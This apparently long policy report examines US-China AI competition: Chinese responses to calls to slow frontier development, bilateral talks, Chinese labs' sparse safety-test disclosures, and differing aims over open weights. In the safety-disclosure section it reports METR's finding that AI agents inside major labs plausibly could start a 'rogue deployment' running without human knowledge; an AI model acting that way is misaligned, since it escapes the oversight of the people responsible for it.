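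Later in the autumn, Tang moved closer to the Western labs' position, saying that recursive self-improvement would need international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). This is the most direct support for cooperation from the head of a Chinese lab, but cooperating on safety does not necessarily mean agreeing to slow down. By contrast, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

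### Would pacing freeze America's lead?

The main Chinese objection is that America would stay ahead if everyone slowed down. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Stan, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The News International quotes Amodei's aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and reports that some analysts already see the chip controls as a slowdown America has forced on China.

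Whether the objection is right depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on some measure of ability and its follower scores 80, and each gains 10 points a month.

- If both halve their speed, the gap stays at 20 points. The follower now needs four months instead of two to reach the leader's present level, so in time the lead has doubled.
- If only the leader halves its speed, the follower catches up in four months.
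- If both agree to stop at 120, the leader gets there in two months and the follower in four. After that they are level.

The objection is therefore strong against an equal speed limit, especially if chip controls also hold the follower back, but it fails against a shared ceiling. A ceiling would give up the lead that Amodei wants democracies to keep, so Washington would probably object instead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while America restricts China's access to computing power, and nobody on either side seems to have a good answer.

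Chinese critics also question the American executives' motives. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) says that the same companies are still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares, and concludes that they want to protect their market position. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua researcher quoted by Stan, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. These points are fair, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it benefits. Altman has said that slowing down hurt OpenAI's competitive position somewhat. Global Times also has its own interests as a state newspaper.

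American politicians make the Chinese argument in reverse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). If each country refuses to slow down because the other won't, both can end up with a risk that neither wanted.

The two sides agree more on which risks to worry about than on how fast to develop AI. Gabriel Wagner, who studies China's AI policy, said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, whose new safety framework also covers recursive self-improvement. At a Hong Kong forum reported in early December, Gao Wen, a computer scientist and government adviser, said "Development is paramount" and rejected a general slowdown, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design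 limits or rewrite their own goals.

Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also called for mandatory incident reporting. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, said all these proposals face the difficulty that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross a limit. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) calls the speakers senior AI figures, but the three named are academics or heads of research institutes, not leaders of the companies that would have to slow down.

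### The talks between governments

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said America had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That week, Amodei had asked the UN Security Council to go further, starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways to verify them, and finally setting up a global alert system. Roytburg (2026) reports both the meeting and Amodei's proposal in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

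Trump and Xi Jinping gave different impressions of what they wanted for AI. Before they met on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said that AI must always be under human control.

When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese statement had one line about preventing security risks from AI and keeping it under human control. Bessent added that the leaders didn't want AI to act autonomously in major military actions. By early December the status of the AI dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

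The Party's main theory journal, Qiushi, used much stronger language that month. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. It did not call for slowing down. A warning in such an authoritative journal makes the subject safer for founders to discuss, so political caution will be a weaker explanation if they stay silent from now on.

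### What taking part shows about belief

Signing the December 2024 pledge is very weak evidence that a company fears advanced AI. The pledge required little extra from signatories, since banks and other customers already expect data protection and reliable models. A telecom operator could sign as easily as a frontier lab, which suggests that the organisers wanted broad industry support more than a promise from the few companies that might build something dangerous.

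Reputation seems to have mattered too. In the Chinese text of the 2025 revision, companies say that such promises are essential to winning society's trust, while in the English text it is the trust of "the international community". The host's Chinese name describes a research network for AI "development and safety", but in its English name safety comes first. These may have been casual translation choices, but they suit readers abroad.

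The state's most visible role was as organiser. A ministry's research institute wrote and revised the pledge, and presented it at a conference that the government uses for diplomacy. That doesn't prove that officials ordered anyone to sign. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories and have raised plenty of money since. An invitation from the ministry's institute may have been enough to persuade companies that depend on regulators' goodwill.

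The Seoul commitments are a better test because they are specific. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed them but have apparently published no safety framework. They may have believed in the aims and found the work harder than expected, or wanted to appear beside OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek did not sign but has published a policy that contains much of what the signatories promised. Judging by these four companies, signing is a poor predictor of what a company will do.

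Not taking part is also weak evidence of indifference to safety. A researcher at DeepSeek or Zhipu who worries about losing control of AI faces travel restrictions in China and had no chance to sign the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. That researcher may have no safe way to share the concern with colleagues abroad, except through a group like Concordia.

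## What the companies disclose about safety tests

A company's published test results are better evidence of its conduct than its signature on a pledge. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for such results for 857 models that the nine main Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review, relaying a Reuters report, gives the totals:

| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
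|---|---|---|
| A safety result that can be matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The count of thirteen releases in the third row comes from subtraction. These releases presumably came with general remarks about safety, or with results that nobody could tie to a particular model.

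The count depends heavily on when results were published. DeepSeek published its safety results for R1 about eight months after the model's weights, when anyone could already download the model, so R1 could be one of the 31 but not one of the nine. Thorbecke wrote in December that 3.6% of releases were "accompanied by" a safety report, but only 1.1% had a result at launch.

### Flagships and small variants

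Developers often release a model in several sizes, along with versions for programming, images or weaker hardware. Suppose a company publishes a flagship and nine smaller versions, with test results only for the flagship. It has tested its most important model, but a count of releases would put its disclosure rate at 10%. This could have a large effect on SemiAnalysis's figure, because Alibaba alone supplied more than half of the total if each of its more than 460 Qwen models was counted.

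China Economic Review gives no separate figures for flagships or for each company, but the totals set some limits. If all 31 results were for flagships, they would cover half the flagships only if the nine companies had released 62, or about seven each. That is possible, so the true rate for flagships may be many times 3.6%. The nine results published at launch would cover half only if there had been 18 flagships, or two per company, and DeepSeek alone has released five (V2, V3, R1, V3.2 and V4). Most flagships must therefore have launched without a published safety result, however SemiAnalysis counted the variants.

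A test result for one version of a model may not hold for another, as with DeepSeek's R1 and V3, so ignoring variants altogether would also be a mistake. However, a version small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

The period matters too. A count that starts in 2021 includes many weak models from years when few people expected such tests.

### Changes since September

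Several companies have disclosed more since the count ended. According to Thorbecke, Tencent published an 81-page system card (similar to a model card) for its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks. Thorbecke also reports that Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in stages, and that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The contents page of Concordia AI's newsletter also mentions Moonshot's curbs and Zhipu's staged release.

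Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and said that the weights and system cards would follow within days. Whether the system cards came out "at launch" depends on whether launch means the announcement or the release of the weights. The release of the weights matters more for safety, because until then Tencent could still have withheld them if the tests had gone badly.

Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). Unlike a filter, this protection remains when users download an open model, though users with suitable data and some skill could train the missing knowledge back in.

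These changes would hardly affect SemiAnalysis's percentage. If the next 50 releases all came with safety test results, the total would rise only to 81 out of 907, or 8.9%, so a new count should start in September 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

Nobody seems to have counted Western releases by SemiAnalysis's rule. The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, which covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six categories. Seven experts graded the companies against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

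| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F | D- | F |
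| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D | D | D- |

Risk assessment is the category closest to the SemiAnalysis count, and it avoids the problem of variants by covering only current flagships. The experts checked whether each company tests for dangerous abilities, how hard its testers try to bring those abilities out, and whether outsiders test the model before release. They also considered bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm. The three leading American companies had documented their tests and worked with outside testers. The experts found little or nothing to assess at the Chinese companies.

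The American grades are mediocre, however. None of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on its flagship model, and almost none had a truly independent review of its tests.

American companies have also let outsiders see more. For a study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. No Chinese developer is known to have allowed a comparable study, which matters most for companies that want their models to build their successors.

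### Does the index favour Western habits?

Several of the Future of Life Institute's indicators fit Western companies better, including signing the European Union's code of practice, reporting to a G7 scheme, publishing a whistleblowing policy and answering the institute's own survey. A company that sells mainly in China has little reason to do some of these things. The institute itself qualified its failing grades for Zhipu and DeepSeek in July 2025.

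The Future of Life Institute has tried to correct for this. It gives the experts a summary of Chinese law, and one of the seven, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In the December 2025 edition, the experts praised Chinese companies for practices their government requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute wrote then that these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

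A rough check of the grades shows that biased indicators can't explain most of the gap between the Chinese companies and the American leaders. Most of the disputed indicators belong to information sharing, but all three Chinese companies did better there than overall, so dropping that category would lower their averages. Dropping governance, which includes the whistleblowing indicators, would raise Zhipu's average to at most 1.06, still below Meta's 1.32. The experts also gave an F to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

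The index relies on what companies disclose, and the institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests thoroughly but doesn't disclose it can get the same F as one that doesn't test.

The current harms category depends less on disclosure because it includes safety benchmarks that outsiders run. The gap is much smaller in this category, where Zhipu and Alibaba scored just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and above Meta. But the category also covers lawsuits, incidents and military use, which counted against some American companies, so the similar grades don't prove that the models behave equally well.

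DeepSeek's grade in the index fell from a D in the previous edition to an F. The index's evidence ends in early June 2026, so the grade does not reflect DeepSeek's later risk policy or the outside assessment the company paid for.

### Concordia's tests of Chinese and Western models

Concordia AI, which carried out that assessment, also tests many companies' models regularly. Its index rates a model's risk in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. A model scores high if it has dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or both.

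*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of the 2025 results, reports that the highest risk score rose within a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored low in all four areas throughout. They were also among the most capable models, so good safeguards must explain their low scores. The hacking risk of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell, which suggests that Chinese companies can reduce the risk of their models even while the models become more capable.

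The 2026 results look more worrying. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may come from a change in the tests, because Concordia launched a new version of its testing platform in July.

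Concordia, a Chinese group, accepts fees from at least one company it tests and depends on good relations with the others. This could make it lenient, but it rates American models as safer than Chinese ones, so it doesn't appear to be protecting local companies.

### Who writes the safety papers

Chinese research on the safety of frontier models is growing quickly. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's earlier count found nearly 15 a month from April 2023 to May 2024. That count included preprints and papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, but excluded work on smaller models. The long rise from 15 is stronger evidence of growth than the rise from 36 to 57, because single months can be unusual.

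Companies probably write few of these papers. Of the 28 main research groups that Concordia identified, 20 are at universities, so at most eight are at companies and state institutes. Shanghai AI Lab, a state institute, co-authored about one paper in ten. EconoTimes gives no share for companies, but the Future of Life Institute, which counted only research on extreme risks, found almost nothing from Alibaba and Zhipu and dozens of papers from each of the leading American labs.

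University researchers can find flaws in a published model, but they usually can't test a model before release or persuade a company to delay it.

### What the companies could say in their defence

The companies may have tested many more models than they have published results for, as China Economic Review acknowledges. State-backed testers have done some of this work. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, published tests of 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. It found serious risks but anonymised most of the results, according to *ChinAI #351*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, so the public often can't tell which models to avoid. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, as *AI Safety in China #26* reports, so it may now know a good deal about the companies' models that the public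 doesn't. Outsiders can't check whether a company ran more tests than it disclosed unless it publishes its old test reports with their dates.

Companies can also point out that they report to regulators. Outsiders can check whether a public chatbot is registered, but not how it scored in the legally required security assessment. Even the full results might include little about extreme risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities still cared mainly about information security and forbidden content, and that the labs generally treated safety as compliance. A company that takes this approach will test what the regulator asks about and has little reason to test anything else.

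A shortage of staff and chips is a more plausible excuse for some companies than for others. Several people told Asia Society that American chip controls leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. This may be true of hacking tests in which an agent works for hours, but simple tests need little computing power. DeepSeek's main test of R1 needed only about 2,240 answers for each version of the model, a tiny load for a company that serves millions of people. A staff shortage is also an unconvincing excuse for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, which have large security teams. ByteDance also has a new safety department, according to the contents page of Concordia's newsletter for 15 October. If figures for each company showed that the large ones publish results no more often than StepFun does, a lack of staff would not be the main reason for failing to publish.

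Publishing a model's weights is partly a form of disclosure, because outsiders can then examine the weights, as they can't with a closed model. A Shanghai lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control, according to Thorbecke. But outsiders can start testing only after the release, when it is too late to prevent it. The weights also don't reveal everything about how a company made a model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found it unclear whether DeepSeek had collected V3's training data from the web itself or used existing datasets.

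The claim that Chinese models are too far behind to be dangerous is the easiest defence to check, because anyone can compare their scores. It is a good defence for most of the 857 releases, which include old and very small models, but a much weaker one for the newest flagships. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, but even then, if an American model acquired a dangerous ability, a Chinese model would have it within that time.

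## Wide use or a decisive lead: Chinese and Western aims compared

American labs publish more about the dangers of their models than Chinese labs do, and their leaders write more about who should have powerful AI first. A common summary of the two sides' aims fits Anthropic and DeepSeek fairly well, OpenAI only loosely, and Zhipu badly. According to this summary, Western labs expect a short race in which a careful developer has to win a decisive advantage, while Chinese labs expect gradual progress and want to catch up and make AI cheap enough for everyone.

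### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued since 2024 that democracies need to lead in powerful AI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that year, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage, keep advanced chips from their adversaries and share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, he wrote that the world would be "bipolar" if China got millions of chips, and that China might then pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get them, he wrote, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes the passage.

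Amodei doesn't trust everyone in America with the technology either. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called China the country most likely to overtake America in AI, then named AI companies as "the next tier of risk".

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, calls for American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. It argues that the countries that build the best systems will shape the rules for everyone, and that whoever first has a model like Mythos can use it to break into other countries' infrastructure. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper safety checks.

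In September Amodei asked the leading labs to slow down, but American companies only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a newsletter essay critical of the argument. With a three-month lead, about the gap on public benchmarks, American labs could spend three extra months on safety before a Chinese lab drew level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic wants a lead of about that length. He can therefore consistently ask for both slower development and tighter chip controls, because the controls would create the time for the slowdown.

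An agreement with China could also create that time, but the plan may make one harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Anthropic thinks safety talks with Chinese experts will go best when America is far ahead. A large lead may give America more leverage, but it also makes an agreement to preserve the existing order less attractive to China.

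In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also wrote that his "Race to the Top" means a company should adopt good safety practices and press its rivals to copy them, not that it should build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He admitted that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

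### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI describes its goal in terms that MiniMax could also use. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He didn't mention China. OpenAI (2026) repeated these principles in its June policy agenda.

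The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman promises wide access without promising many competing providers, so everyone could have AGI and still depend on OpenAI for it. Altman also says that OpenAI may sometimes have to limit its users' freedom to make society more resilient to new dangers such as engineered pathogens.

Google DeepMind's recent public statements are less detailed. In August 2026, co-founder Demis Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the changes would accelerate work on AGI. It also puts Gemini's monthly users at more than 950 million. Hassabis's own view seems closer to the idea of a careful leader. ChinaTalk, drawing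 on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, describes him as convinced that powerful technology should stay with those who understand it best.

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the best-known Western case for open weights. He argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let more people benefit from AI. He thought closing models would deprive American universities and small companies of good ones without keeping the weights from China, whose spies could steal them anyway. He also wanted America to stay ahead, and presented an open ecosystem as the way for it and its allies to keep a lasting first-mover advantage. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release.

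### The case for wide use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, by spreading it through many industries. He says this diffusion takes decades and needs many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but America became the stronger industrial power because it was better at spreading machine tools and the skills to use them.

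In earlier work, Ding found that China was worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than its research record would suggest, so his theory doesn't imply that China is winning. AI Plus, the state's plan for getting AI into every industry, shows that officials want diffusion, but the plan alone doesn't show that they are good at it.

Bauschard makes a similar argument about the present. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles, and it isn't obvious which country would be "ahead". He also points out that even with a better model, someone still has to obtain the minerals, make the parts and train the engineers needed to build drones.

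Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. This objection is weaker, because Amodei considers both possibilities in the passage Bauschard quotes. He says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of AI, and that if they keep control, they could dominate democracies militarily.

The disagreement is largely about whether a lead in AI grows by itself. Electricity didn't improve itself, so countries that started late had time to adopt it. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader might get too far ahead for late starters to do the same. Anthropic expects this, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods. So far the public record doesn't show a growing lead, since the best open models have stayed about three to four months behind the best closed ones. But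 Amodei says the sharp acceleration began only in the summer of 2026, so most of that record predates it.

Chinese researchers often use examples to make the case for wide use. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, explained why his team had released so many small models. He said a younger colleague had told him that a tiny model would help students with little computing power finish their degrees, and that users in Pakistan had asked for Urdu because they had no good model in that language. He also said that many people in Africa still had only basic phones, and that if a developer's goal isn't to help all of humanity, "it might be better not to do it at all". ChinaTalk published a translation of his remarks in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

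### The aims side by side

Two companies from each country show the differences within each side as well as between them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cure most major diseases and create abundance, with democracies in the lead | General AI for as many people as possible | AGI, then cheap AI for everyone | AGI equal to all human intelligence, then superintelligence |
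| Expected pace | Transformative AI by 2028; AI already speeds up AI research | Hard to predict, so release in steps | No critical point, but progress accelerates | An irreversible wave; AI already trains AI |
| Who should hold the technology | Careful companies in democracies, under outside checks | Users everywhere, through services such as OpenAI's | Everyone, through open weights, perhaps including the strongest | Every developer, through open weights |
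| Main danger | An authoritarian lead; loss of control | Power in a few hands; pathogens and cyberattacks | Liang named none to investors; company policy covers misuse and loss of control | Superintelligence without matching work on alignment |
| Role of the state | Control chip exports, require testing, limit speed | Help society to adapt and share the gains | A small investor at first, now a larger one; Liang expects no rescue | Sets the national strategy that AI must serve |

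The third row shows the clearest difference between the two countries. DeepSeek and Zhipu want outsiders to have their models' weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI offer access to models they continue to control. The rows on goal and pace show no split by country.

### Where the contrast fails

Tang Jie of Zhipu is the hardest to fit into the usual summary that Chinese labs seek wide use and Western labs seek a decisive lead. His line that not reaching the summit is failure doesn't show that he wants to be first, since a company could reach the summit second. But in his July 2026 letter he also writes that whoever first raises the upper limit of intelligence by an inch can redefine what every industry is able to do, and that rapid iteration directly widens the gap between generations of AI. Here he reasons like someone in a race, and his argument is close to Anthropic's argument that a lead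 compounds.

Liang Wenfeng sounds calmer, but he too expects AI to speed up AI research. In The Low Down's translation, he told his investors that he saw no ceiling to improving language models by making them larger, so his calm doesn't come from expecting AI to level off. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot went further at the January event where Lin spoke. He quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, that equated giving up AGI with giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and he said that fear must not halt progress.

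Some people at Chinese labs feel as much pressure to race as people at Californian labs do. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes code that makes models run faster on chips, published a personal blog post in September 2026 that spread widely. He expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. He wrote that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

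Liu also believes it matters a great deal who builds the most advanced AI first. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that Chinese readers were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu agrees with Amodei that permanent control of the best AI would give its holder enormous power. But Amodei concludes that democracies should stay ahead, while Liu concludes that nobody should be able to keep the best AI to themselves.

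Western aims don't fully match this division either. Anthropic says "race" is a misleading word because the competition has no finish line. It treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts, and thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply. This partly matches Ding's argument, but Anthropic still ranks model intelligence first.

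Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist, has worked in both countries. He told the January meeting that research cultures may differ more among American labs than between American and Chinese ones.

### Chinese estimates of overtaking America

At that meeting, the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026, Chinese speakers also gave frank estimates of who will lead. Speakers warned of the gap with the best American models, according to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026). The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

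Yao thought the probability was "quite high". He said that once someone discovers a method, Chinese teams copy it quickly and often improve on it, as Chinese companies did with electric cars. But he said China would need to make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and develop a better market for business software. It would also need more researchers willing to work on unsolved problems, such as continual learning.

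Lin called it a dangerous question, because speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. When pressed for a number, he said 20%, which he called "already very optimistic". John Liu's news analysis, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "below 20 percent". He seems to have meant 20% as an upper limit. He estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He said American labs put much of theirs into research on next-generation models, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's.

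Tang gave no figure. In his talk earlier that day, he said that open releases might make people feel China had caught up, but that the gap "might still be widening" because most American models were closed. He still thought Chinese researchers who persisted might be the ones to make it to the end.

Lin's pessimism is more likely than Yao's optimism to have been sincere, because the audience and the organisers would have preferred good news. Lin could still have been wrong. Nine months after he spoke, Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly came close to the best available model. Neither man defined "most advanced", and a company could have the most users without having the best model.

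These estimates affect what kind of mission makes sense. If China has a 20% chance of having the leading company, and five Chinese companies are equally likely to be that company, each has a 4% chance. A founder whose plan works only if he comes first would therefore be very likely to fail, while one who wants to spread cheap AI could succeed from second or fifth place. Chinese founders may talk about wide use because they value it, or because it is the goal they can realistically reach.

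### Belief, position or state priorities

The remaining difference has three possible explanations. The first is that Chinese founders believe AI should be open and cheap, and would still believe it if they led. The second is that they hold their views because those views suit a follower short of chips. ChinaTalk says that a follower has an interest in hoping "that the race remains far from over". The third is that the Chinese state wants wide use and self-reliance, and companies act accordingly.

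All three predict open, cheap models from a company in second place. They would come apart if a Chinese lab took the lead.

| If a Chinese lab took the lead | Belief | Position | State priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of its best model | Published much as before | Delayed or kept private | Published or withheld as officials decide |
| Prices | Stay low | Rise, since customers have no equal alternative | Low if officials still want wide adoption |
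| Timing of any change | Depends on each founder | Each company changes as it pulls ahead | Many companies change at once |
| Talk about danger | Much the same | More warnings about rivals catching up carelessly | Follows official documents |

No Chinese lab has led the field overall, so the evidence so far comes from smaller tests.

The strongest evidence that competitive position explains openness is that companies outside China behave the same way. The American companies with the best models keep them closed, while Meta published weights when it was trying to catch up, and Amazon, which isn't among the leaders, makes Ergo, the best American open model in Raschka's December 2026 comparison. American companies that are behind would have less reason to publish weights if openness were mainly a Chinese belief. The chip shortage also supports this explanation. Anthropic cites an estimate that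 Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which would double Nvidia's advantage from 25 to 50 times. Liang told his investors that China might have a structural advantage in cost and products but perhaps no broader one, and a lab in that situation would choose to compete on price whatever its founder believed.

Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Chinese labs were moving away from open source and keeping their best models private. That was true of some Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance models, but Moonshot has since published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu those of GLM-5.3. The companies that keep their best models private mostly have large cloud businesses or apps that can sell them. A company's business may therefore affect its decision to release a model as much as its rank in the field does. Baidu, for example, opened its models after DeepSeek's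 success and closed its next large one within the year, but it wasn't leading the field at either time.

The evidence that belief motivates openness is stronger at DeepSeek than at other labs. Liang has named AGI as his goal since 2023 and says he has held prices below what customers would pay. Liu's post adds an employee's view, which a founder's interviews can't provide. He writes that the company's openness is why he joined and why he has stayed. If many of his colleagues feel the same, closing the best model could drive researchers away, and Liang has called losing people the company's biggest risk. The researchers' beliefs could then keep the models open even if Liang's changed. DeepSeek neither endorsed Liu's post nor asked him to remove it.

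State priorities explain the limits on open releases better than they explain the labs' choices. Officials let Moonshot publish a model close to the frontier, and their draft export rules would allow most open releases but ban exports of some technology for writing malicious code. This suggests that the government will tolerate open releases until models gain abilities that officials want to keep in China. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, says that Beijing also wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards, and widely used Chinese models help it to get one.

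The same three explanations apply to American labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that preserves everyone's rank suits the company in first place, just as a long race suits the one behind. But Anthropic's views have also lost it customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told a Senate committee that it had barred majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models, which he said no other frontier developer had done. However, this policy also fits Anthropic's campaign for export controls.

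People on both sides tend to attribute their own views to belief and their rivals' views to self-interest. When Zhang described Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI, the acquaintance was baffled that it could be as simple as a commitment to democracy and an expectation that AI will bring great power. Zhang says political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do. Western readers who attribute Chinese openness entirely to the chip shortage may be making the same mistake.

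On the present evidence, the labs' positions explain most of their difference over open weights. Liang and Tang appear to pursue AGI out of belief, even though safer businesses are available. The difference over pace is smaller than it looks, since both also expect AI to help build its successors.

The best test of whether Chinese labs release models because they believe in wide use would be a Chinese model that led in general ability but was no better than others at hacking or biology. DeepSeek's risk policy sets a separate tier for each danger, so it would give little reason to withhold such a model, and officials would have less reason to object on security grounds. Safety would therefore be a poor justification for keeping the model private. If its maker published the weights and kept the price low, that would be much stronger evidence of belief in wide use than there has been so far.
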